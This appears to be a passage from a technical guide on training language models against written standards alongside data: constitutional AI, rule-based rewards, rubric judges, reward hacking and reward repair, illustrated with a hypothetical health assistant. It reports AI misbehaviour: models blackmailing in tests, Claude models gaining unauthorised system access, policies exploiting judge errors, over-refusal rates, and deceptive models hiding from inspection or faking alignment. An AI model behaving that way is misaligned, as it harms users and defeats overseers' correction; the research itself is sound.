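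Another set of experiments taught the values earlier, through documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not target blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The models also learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information in chat form. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character they had read about.

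The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The later training differed from OpenAI's, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which supports what the documents teach. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct mathematics and code, while Baines and colleagues added examples that contradicted the documents. An early value signal seems to last best when later training agrees with it.

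Finally, the researchers changed the reinforcement-learning tasks by adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed and making the background instructions more varied. Scores on the dilemmas then improved slightly faster. The researchers don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

### Why alignment training can still generalise poorly

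Lindsey wrote *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026 on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally. He said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*. In that study, the obvious approach of training on cases like the test generalised poorly. The good results came from the best of many datasets, which the researchers could identify only because they had held out other tests. Even the document training that cut the blackmail rate by more than two-thirds left it at 19%.

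The dilemmas also cover only a few kinds of temptation. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer can still be prone to motivated reasoning and willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In summer 2026, later Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that deliberately ran without some safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to both of those faults in the models and to poor operational security.

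Known failures are easier to repair than ones nobody has thought to test for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed post-training fixes for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test kept out of development, in longer conversations and on larger models. This gives the health company a reason to turn every failure it discovers into a test.

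### Shifting the weight gradually

Instead of switching abruptly, a company can change the weight $w_t$ on the data-rich objective at each training step $t$:

$$L_t = w_t\,L_{\text{data}} + (1-w_t)\,L_{\text{written}}$$

In the earlier example with losses $a^2$ and $(a-1)^2$, the best value of $a$ is $1-w_t$. If the weight falls slowly from 1 to 0.2, $a$ rises from 0 to 0.8. It also ends at 0.8 if the weight drops to 0.2 at once and training continues for long enough. When a problem has a single best solution, the result after enough training depends only on the final weight.

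Training a large network can lead to many different solutions, so the path training takes may affect which one it reaches, but there is little evidence on this. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives a theoretical reason to give the value objective some weight early on. He considers training a model to imitate a human who can consult the model, while overseers inspect it periodically. If the model became deceptive between inspections, it might learn to hide this. In another version, training minimises both the imitation error and the overseers' estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so the oversight influences the model throughout. Tice and colleagues similarly suggest that a model with good values at the start of post-training may be less likely to acquire a bad goal and then protect it by pretending to be aligned.

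A gradual shift also produces intermediate versions, so the company can stop at the last one that passes its tests. It should usually keep some weight on the earlier objective, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's text-prediction term. Mixing old data into a later stage is called *replay*. Baines and colleagues, for example, used equal amounts of new documents and ordinary pretraining text.

A small dataset limits how far the weight can shift towards it. Suppose each training step uses 64 examples, and the share drawn from the clinicians' 100 graded answers rises steadily from 0 to 20% over 1,000 steps. The assistant would train on each graded answer about 64 times and could memorise it. The company needs many more examples that apply the standard before it can give the standard much weight late in training.

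### Choosing an order and testing whether it lasted

It is sensible to train first on the objective that teaches ability, and to train on an objective with known systematic errors before the one that corrects them. The health assistant would train on text, then ratings, then examples that apply the written standard. The company can add documents explaining the standard and its reasons before the ratings, but it shouldn't rely on their effect lasting through the later training.

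1. **Look for conflicts in the later data.** A random sample of 100 ratings has an 87% chance of including at least one conflict if 2% of ratings conflict with the standard, but it could easily miss rarer conflicts. An LLM judge can search the rest for cases where a popular answer breaks the standard.
2. **Train comparison versions.** One should skip the value stage, and another should use documents on the same subjects with the opposite message. OpenAI's version of this second comparison showed that most of the apparent benefit on chat tests did not depend on the message.
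3. **Test before and after every switch.** The tests should cover cases like the training data, cases in a different form (such as an assistant that can book appointments) and abilities from the earlier stage, such as calculating doses. A gain only on the first kind suggests shallow change, and a loss on the last kind suggests forgetting.
4. **Judge what the assistant does when the objectives conflict.** Its description of the standard is not enough, since the charter model kept endorsing rules it had stopped following.
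5. **Try to undo the stage.** The company can train a copy further on ordinary later data, and another copy on the same data with 2% contrary examples, then repeat the tests.

The last step needs new grades from clinicians. If they grade 50 answers before the extra training and 50 after it, a fall from 90% to 80% in the share that meet the standard could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a fall of that size takes about 200 answers in each group. Ten answers in each group would be enough to show a fall as large as the charter model's, from 90% to 13%.

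## Using the written objective to label data

The health company's clinicians have time to grade 100 answers, but an LLM judge could apply the same standard to a million. The company would write the standard as a list of criteria, have the judge score answers against it, and compare a sample of the scores with clinicians' grades. If the scores and grades agreed well enough, the company would train the assistant on the judge's scores. The written objective would then have as many labels as there are user ratings, though the company might still have to balance the two objectives.

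Developers use four main versions of this idea.

| Method | What people provide | What a language model produces | What the assistant trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | A short list of principles | Rewritten answers, and comparisons between answers | The rewritten answers, then a reward model fitted to the comparisons |
| Rule-based rewards | Detailed rules and a few hundred labelled answers | Verdicts on small yes-or-no statements | A weighted sum of the verdicts, added to a reward model |
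| Deliberative alignment | The text of a policy | Reasoning that applies the policy | The reasoning and answers, then a judge's score |
| Rubric rewards | Expert answers, or the criteria themselves | Marks on each criterion, and often the criteria too | The weighted share of criteria met |

### Constitutional AI

In Anthropic's original version, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model trained only to be helpful answered provocative requests. It criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

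Next, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose the one that better fitted a randomly chosen principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness without human labels. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so even this early version combined a written objective with a large supply of human labels. They then fitted one reward model to both sets and trained the policy on it.

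Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and about as helpful. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while its older human labels tended to reward evasion. The new model's training labels therefore matched the test instructions more closely.

When trained for too long, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Anthropic still used the rewriting step in 2026, for the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*.

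### Rule-based rewards

A principle that favours the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, replaces such principles with simple true-or-false statements, such as that an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then define which combinations are ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each kind of request.

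They added the result to a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is typically the grader's probability for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 requests. A program then looked for weights under which the better of any two answers scores at least one point higher.

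For example, suppose the helpfulness model gives a polite refusal 1 point and a harmful answer 3 points, and the grader estimates their chances of containing forbidden content at 5% and 95%. A weight of −3 on forbidden content gives totals of 0.85 and 0.15, which ranks the refusal higher but by too small a margin. A weight of −4 gives 0.8 and −0.8, which is a large enough margin.

People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. Members of the team then judged answers from three models without knowing which model wrote each one.

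| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score counts unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally bad. By that measure, training with human safety labels was worse than training with no safety labels. A designer who worried more about unsafe answers might rank the models differently.

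Another comparison is directly relevant to how the health company should use its 100 grades. On a medium-sized model, training the reward model on 518 human-labelled answers gave a combined score of 81.5, while using 518 labels to tune the grader gave 94.1. Different people labelled the two sets, and the automatic test relied on the same kind of statements as the training. Still, the result suggests that a few expert labels may be more useful for correcting a grader than as training examples.

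The method needs a capable grader. The largest model Mu and colleagues tried had an average accuracy of 93.6% on the statements, compared with 74.8% for a medium-sized model and 43.8% for the smallest. They also expected the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay.

### Deliberative alignment

A model trained by either of these methods learns from labels and doesn't need access to the text of the standard. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the text as well. The developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and put the relevant part of a safety policy in its instructions. The model reasons about a request and answers it, and a judge with access to the policy filters out poor examples.

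The developers then delete the policy from the instructions and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so it learns to recall the policy and reason from it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning with the same judge. People write the policies but don't have to label any answers. This gives the model practice in applying a standard to requests, unlike training on documents about the standard.

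In one example, a user encoded a request for payment methods that the police could not trace. The model decoded it in its reasoning, compared it with the policy and refused. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. But o1 also reasons at length before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed.

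*STAR-1* (2025) built an open version because earlier work had not released usable policies or data. It wrote eight policies, matched them to 41,000 requests and had DeepSeek-R1 reason about each request, then trained on a final set of 1,000 examples. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model.

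### Rubric rewards

Rubric rewards extend the checklist idea to open-ended questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each of 20,000 medical questions its own list of 7 to 20 criteria, which GPT-4o wrote with a reference answer in view. In the simplest version, a judge marks each criterion as met ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

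$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In a smaller experiment, they trained on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. Here the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark, a method that had generally worked better than the weighted sum.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
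| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model can therefore write criteria about as useful as a physician's if it has a good answer to work from. A single general list used for every question, like the health company's standard, did worse in the main experiments because it missed what each question required. To get the full benefit, the company would need someone competent to write or check reference answers to thousands of questions.

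*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubric rewards have become a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. Developers also combine them with automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which mixing checkable problems with rubric-scored questions gave better results than using either alone.

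### When a judge misreads one criterion

Suppose a user reports chest pain that spreads to the left arm. Answer A tells the user to call an ambulance now, because this can be a sign of a heart attack. Answer B correctly lists several possible causes, explains that only an examination can tell them apart, and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts until tomorrow. The judge treats any advice to see a doctor as advice to get emergency care.

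| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B as the judge marks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 5 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Makes only correct factual claims | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Explains what is uncertain and why | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Describes other possible causes | 1 | Not met | Met | Met |
| **Score** | | **0.8** | **0.5** | **1.0** |

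The judge marks A correctly but misreads B, so B wins by 0.2 when it should lose by 0.3. If the judge consistently misreads answers like B, B wins every time. If it made the mistake at random, A would still win on average as long as the mistake affected fewer than 60% of those answers.

The company could easily miss the problem when it checks the judge against its clinicians. If 5 of their 100 graded answers resemble B, the judge gets 5 of 400 verdicts wrong and agrees with the clinicians on almost 99%. The company should therefore check each criterion separately and include extra emergencies. It should also exclude any grades it used to improve the judge's instructions.

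As with the user ratings, a consistent bias limits how useful the judge's scores can be, however many there are. With the judge, the company no longer has a shortage of labels, but it still has to weigh a few trusted labels against many biased ones.

### How training exploits a judge's errors

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on answers to 1,000 medical questions by comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

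| Judge | Agrees with the majority | Wrongly marks as met | Wrongly marks as not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

All four judges were too generous more often than they were too strict. The three reference models are an imperfect standard, but they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with each other.

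The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. All three reference models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. The judge was right about 83% of the time on ordinary answers, but by the end it was wrong about most of the criteria it had newly marked as met. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

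On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Gunjal and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini both to give rewards and to grade their main results, so some of the improvement they reported may not have been real.

The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, it accepted an answer that contained only some of the things a criterion required. In the second, it inferred a statement the answer never made. In the third, it accepted something related in place of what the criterion required, as with answer B. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

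Yang and colleagues found a similar split with another model and set of medical rubrics. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness between the judges could not explain why one score rose while the other fell.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds one known bias at a time by giving a 0.5-point bonus for a certain feature. Training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 when answers got a bonus for praising themselves.

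In two of eight settings, the policy never learned to exploit the bonus. In the other six, it tended to learn this sooner when the rewarded feature was already correlated with good answers. Disclaimers could be such a feature for the health company, since careful answers often contain them.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A policy can also earn a high score for worse answers, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference models to compare answers from before and after medical training with the stronger judge. The models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they could not. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual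 correctness by 0.85.

The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 9% depended on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. People can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not test whether changing the balance of the criteria would prevent the decline. No clinicians judged which answers were better overall.

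### Conflicts and open cases in published specifications

Even a specification that people have worked on for years can fail to settle a case. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms then have to choose between conflicting or incomplete principles. An LLM judge that labels the data makes that choice many thousands of times.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 410,000 requests that set one value against another. Three LLM judges read all of OpenAI's Model Spec and decided whether 5,000 answers to such requests complied with it. Any two judges agreed on only 68–77% of answers, and kappa across all three was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

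For example, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude Sonnet 4 objected that it left out established science. Both interpretations of the specification are defensible, but a developer who trained on one judge's labels would adopt that judge's interpretation without choosing to. In another case, the judges passed both a bare refusal and a refusal that offered safe alternatives, because the specification did not distinguish between them.

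In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) divided the text of the August 2026 version into 405 rules and grouped related rules of equal priority. Claude Opus 5 then looked for situations in which no answer could satisfy two rules at once. For each conflict, it had to describe the situation and explain why the rest of the document did not resolve it. It reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them.

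In one of these, a developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" that a program will process. One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. In another case, a user who has described putting her child at risk asks to hear that she isn't a bad mother. One passage permits polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery.

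An honest answer would technically follow both of the last two rules, since the assistant doesn't have to do what a rule only permits. But a judge that relied on the first passage could reward reassurance, while one that relied on the second would penalize it. The health company's standard needs to settle the same question for frightened patients.

OpenAI's developers responded positively to the five reports and began internal discussions. The total number of conflicts may be higher, because the search did not cover every pair of rules and the reviewers checked only the conflicts that the model flagged.

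### Narrower criteria, several judges and revised text

The company could split the emergency criterion in its rubric into two, each worth 2.5 points. One would require the answer to name an ambulance or emergency department, and the other to tell the user to go now. If the judge still wrongly gave B credit for one, B would score 0.75 and A would still win. Narrower criteria also make it easier for clinicians to see which part the judge has misread. But if each new criterion rewards another piece of content, answers may become longer, so the company should also write criteria for things to avoid.

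Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a misreading that all three share, the majority is wrong 8.1% of the time. The judges' errors follow a similar pattern, which suggests that they probably share some of them, so the company should measure how often its judges are wrong together. It could instead spend the money on one better judge, although in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues a better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out.

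Yang and colleagues tried removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no shortcut could earn points every time. For the largest model, with half the criteria removed, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. Quality still fell from its peak. Without the method, the science score had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping training then would have helped more than removing criteria.

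*RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faults in rubrics before training, on the grounds that methods applied during training leave them in place. The company could also search its standard for conflicts before training. The search by Xie and colleagues cost about $56, plus the reviewers' time. Simpler requests for a model to find conflicts in the whole document produced 25 reports, all wrong, so the model needs to work on small groups of rules and justify each report. Clinicians would then decide which rule should take priority and add the case to the standard as an example. They could also use selected grades to correct the judge.

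These repairs can't measure a quality that nobody thought to include. Users may notice some of those qualities, such as the excessive length of a three-page answer telling them to rest. The company therefore has reason to keep some weight on user ratings, or at least require a minimum rating, even after a judge has labelled a million answers.

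## Correcting the written objective with human feedback

The company can treat its written standard as evidence of what the clinicians want, and correct it with further evidence, rather than following it to the letter. This is useful only if the company knows where it can trust the standard.

### A reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Their method, *inverse reward design*, infers from the written reward which rewards its designer may have meant.

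The method describes behaviour by counting features, such as squares of grass crossed, and gives each feature a weight. Let $w$ be a candidate for the true weights, $\tilde w$ the written weights, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature counts that $\tilde w$ produces in training. Then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the written reward, and $\beta$ is the designer's skill at choosing rewards. $Z(w)$ is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written.

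For example, suppose a robot in training can reach its target along a dirt path or across a lawn, and the designer chooses between a reward that leads it along the path and one that leads it across the lawn. With $\beta = 1$, the designer picks the path reward 88% of the time if the path scores two points higher under the true weights, and 12% of the time if the lawn scores two points higher. A written reward that sends the robot along the path is therefore about 7.4 times as likely under the first set of weights as under the second.

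After its release, the robot meets lava, which the designer never considered. Training contained no lava, so every weight on lava fits the written reward equally well. Suppose the direct route scores 7 points plus whatever a square of lava is worth, while a detour scores 4.

| True value of the lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −3 | 4 |
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| +10 | 17 | 4 |
| Average of the three | 7 | 4 |
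| Worst of the three | −3 | 4 |

A robot that plans for the average of the plausible rewards drives into the lava, as it would if it took the written weight of zero for lava literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. In simple simulated grids, it reliably avoided the lava. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target. The method then had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched behaviour based on the classifier's non-linear output, and work out how uncertain the weights were.

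Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will matter more than caution alone.

The health company can apply this idea without the mathematics. If its clinicians tested the standard only on questions about adults, a penalty for needless referrals may have worked well in every test. The penalty could still be wrong for a newborn with a fever, who needs urgent assessment even if the baby seems otherwise well. The company should record the kinds of questions it tested and have the assistant refer questions of any other kind to a clinician.

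Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that add up weighted features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) needs only a set of possible true rewards whose probabilities a computer can approximately update. A harder problem is that Hadfield-Menell's original method treats designers' mistakes as random. In the grid experiment by Booth and colleagues, participants shared the habit of grading each state separately, and a robot that relied on their rewards could have inferred the wrong objective.

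Asking designers for less at a time may help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has them write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards, treating each as a separate piece of evidence. This made the task easier and improved overall performance. The company's clinicians could likewise write one short standard for questions about medicines and another for emergencies.

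### Combining sources that conflict

The company's ratings are also evidence about the same values, but they may contradict the standard. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat well and give in to temptation. The rewards inferred from her words and from her choices conflict, so at least one is confidently wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which.

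The standard way to combine two sources is to multiply their likelihoods. This works if the company has an accurate model of how each source errs, but it can create false confidence otherwise. Suppose the company wants to know how many points to deduct for a missed emergency. The estimate is 10 from the clinicians' grades and 0 from the ratings, each with a standard error of 1 and normally distributed errors. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 5 with a standard error of 0.7, so the company becomes confident in a number that is very unlikely given either source alone.

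The conflict makes the peak of the combined likelihood about 70 billion times lower than it would be if the sources agreed. But the last step rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, which removes this sign of conflict. The standard error is 0.7, the same as it would be if both sources had given a value of 5.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the system fall back on a broad range of possible rewards and learn more before it does anything irreversible. They want this range to have four properties:

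- It includes every reward that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source has a few weights wrong.
- It includes rewards that lead to every compromise between the sources.
- If both sources lead to the same behaviour in some respect, so does every reward in the range.
- The behaviours that the two sources favour are about equally common in it.

The second property matters when a system can ask questions. Suppose Alice's assistant has to choose among a \$1 flight that takes nine hours, a \$2 flight that takes five, a \$6 flight that takes two and a \$9 flight that takes one. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, but she usually buys cheap ones. If one source weights time nine times as heavily as money and the other does the reverse, averaging their weights selects the \$2 flight. A range with the second property keeps all four flights as possible choices, so the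 assistant has a reason to ask her.

*Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) blends behaviour instead of weights. It picks a random proportion, say 30%, and simulates runs in which 30% follow the first reward and the rest follow the second. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would explain all the runs together. Repeating this with other proportions produces a range of rewards.

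Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any reward in this range does at least as well on average, measured by the true reward, as it would following the worse of the two sources. The proof assumes that the agent plans in a particular, slightly random way. The guarantee is not much use if both sources are bad.

A variant, MIRD-IF, starts from all the rewards that mix the two sources weight by weight.

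| Method | Includes mixes of individual weights | Includes all compromises | Keeps behaviour the sources share | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | Only if they agree on all behaviour | No |
| Multiplied normal likelihoods | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mix also agrees on all behaviour | Yes |

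The weighted sum's weakness in the fourth column could matter for the health company. For example, one answer might score 1 on the standard and 0 on the ratings, and another 0 and 1, with both saying when to seek urgent care. A third answer might score 0.8 on each but leave out that advice. An equally weighted sum would pick the third answer, even though the best answer by the standard and the best by the ratings both include the advice.

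MIRD avoids this, but it also preserves mistakes that the standard and the ratings share. If both favour long lists of possible causes, MIRD treats that preference as settled. MIRD-IF treats fewer preferences as settled.

A simulated kitchen illustrates the drawback of this caution. The robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough that later becomes cake or toast, and it can't undo any step. One source gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. When choosing each action, the robot applies a penalty for losing the ability to satisfy other rewards in its range.

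With MIRD, the robot makes dough, since both sources favour something made from dough. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because both 3s might be mistakes and pasta might be best. Either choice could be right, depending on how much the designer trusts the sources when they agree. In another test, where making dough was clearly sensible, both methods sometimes left the robot doing nothing.

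Multiplying the likelihoods made the robot too cautious when the sources agreed. One source gave cake 1 point and the other gave it about 0.1, so both favoured baking a cake. The combined estimate was 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71. That left a 22% chance that cake is bad, so the robot refused to bake.

These results come from a toy kitchen, and MIRD would require a lot of computation in a realistic setting because each reward in the range requires a new round of inverse reinforcement learning. The main lesson for the company is to check whether its sources conflict before combining them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that two sources narrow the possible rewards further than either alone only if each rules out rewards that the other allows. Within a single environment, most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities about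 the reward, so collecting data from several environments may be more useful.

### Adding a learned correction

Inverse reward design relies on the written reward to work at least in training. If training itself produces bad behaviour, somebody has to look at that behaviour and correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate the correction with a method they call *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR). It keeps the written reward and adds a learned term:

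$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action and $s'$ the situation that follows. Together they make one *transition*. A neural network computes the correction $g$, which starts at zero. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from a *reference policy*, such as an older system or one that imitates a few human examples.
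3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair, with one run from each policy.
4. Fit $g$ to all the comparisons so far.

The fourth step minimises a loss with three terms. For a run $\tau$, let $g(\tau)$ be the total correction over its transitions:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{average}_{\text{written reward right}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{average}_{\text{written reward wrong}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\right]$$

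The first term is the usual loss for fitting a reward to preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The second covers pairs that the original written reward ordered correctly, and discourages changes to either run's reward. The third covers pairs that it ordered wrongly, and discourages changes to the reward of the run that people preferred, so the easiest way to fix the ordering is to lower the other run's reward.

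### A correction to two transitions

Suppose a user has had a headache for several days, and each possible response is a single transition. The written reward gives 3 points for reassuring the user, 2 for asking about warning signs before giving advice, and 1 for sending the user to hospital. Clinicians would rank asking about warning signs highest, then hospital, then reassurance. The trained assistant reassures the user because that scores highest, while the reference policy, a very cautious older version, sends everyone to hospital.

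The clinicians compare these two responses and prefer hospital. The written reward gave this choice a probability of 12%. To raise it to 73%, training has to shift the difference between the two scores by 3 points in favour of hospital. The preference loss alone splits this shift equally between the two transitions, but with a strong third term, almost all of it comes from lowering the score for reassurance.

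| Response | Written reward | Preference loss alone | PBRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure the user | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Send the user to hospital | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Ask about warning signs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **What the assistant does next** | Reassures | Sends to hospital | Asks |

Both corrections are consistent with the clinicians' choice, but the assistant learns to copy the reference policy from the preference loss alone. PBRR leads it to the best response, even though no one has compared that response with another yet. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in cases like this with $n$ possible actions, PBRR needs one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes $n/2$ on average, or 50 for 100 possible responses.

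PBRR can also stop too early. Suppose there is a fourth response, arranging a same-day call from a nurse, which clinicians would like best but the written reward scores at 0.5. In the next round, the clinicians compare asking with the hospital response and prefer asking. The written reward already ranks asking higher, so PBRR changes nothing and the assistant never tries the nurse call.

### The assumption about over-rewarding

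The third term makes sense if the written reward is mostly too generous, so that bad behaviour scores too highly and good behaviour scores about right. These errors deserve attention because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists both high and mediocre scores for bad outputs as harmful errors. If an assistant's answers average 2 points and the best possible answer scores 5, a bad answer that scores 4 may stall training for a while as the policy settles near it.

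But a reward can also be too harsh on good behaviour, as when a standard penalises every referral. PBRR therefore reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ over successive rounds. As they approach zero, the loss becomes the ordinary preference loss, which can raise a score as easily as lower it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in a simulated garden by penalising an agent for visiting three of the nine tomato plants it was supposed to water. PBRR still came close to the best possible result but needed more comparisons.

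### What the proofs cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove an upper limit on PBRR's total regret over $T$ rounds of feedback, assuming that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The limit grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the limit on average regret per round. An earlier method that learns from preferences without a written reward has the same limit up to a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't show that starting from a written reward saves any comparisons.

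The theorem also applies to a version of PBRR that the benchmarks didn't include. When the reference policy isn't informative enough, this version compares the two policies whose difference is most uncertain. Finding that pair is impractical with neural networks, so the tested version always uses the reference policy.

A second theorem shows that, in that simpler version, once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. This requires error-free judgements of how far each run falls short of the best one, and a corrected reward that agrees with all of those judgements. The benchmarks used noisy judgements of total reward, so they don't strictly meet these conditions. The guarantee is also of little use if the reference policy is poor.

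### Results on four benchmarks

The case for PBRR therefore depends on its experiments, which used four simulated tasks with written rewards that were known to go wrong. The last column compares PBRR with a method that learned the whole reward from preferences.

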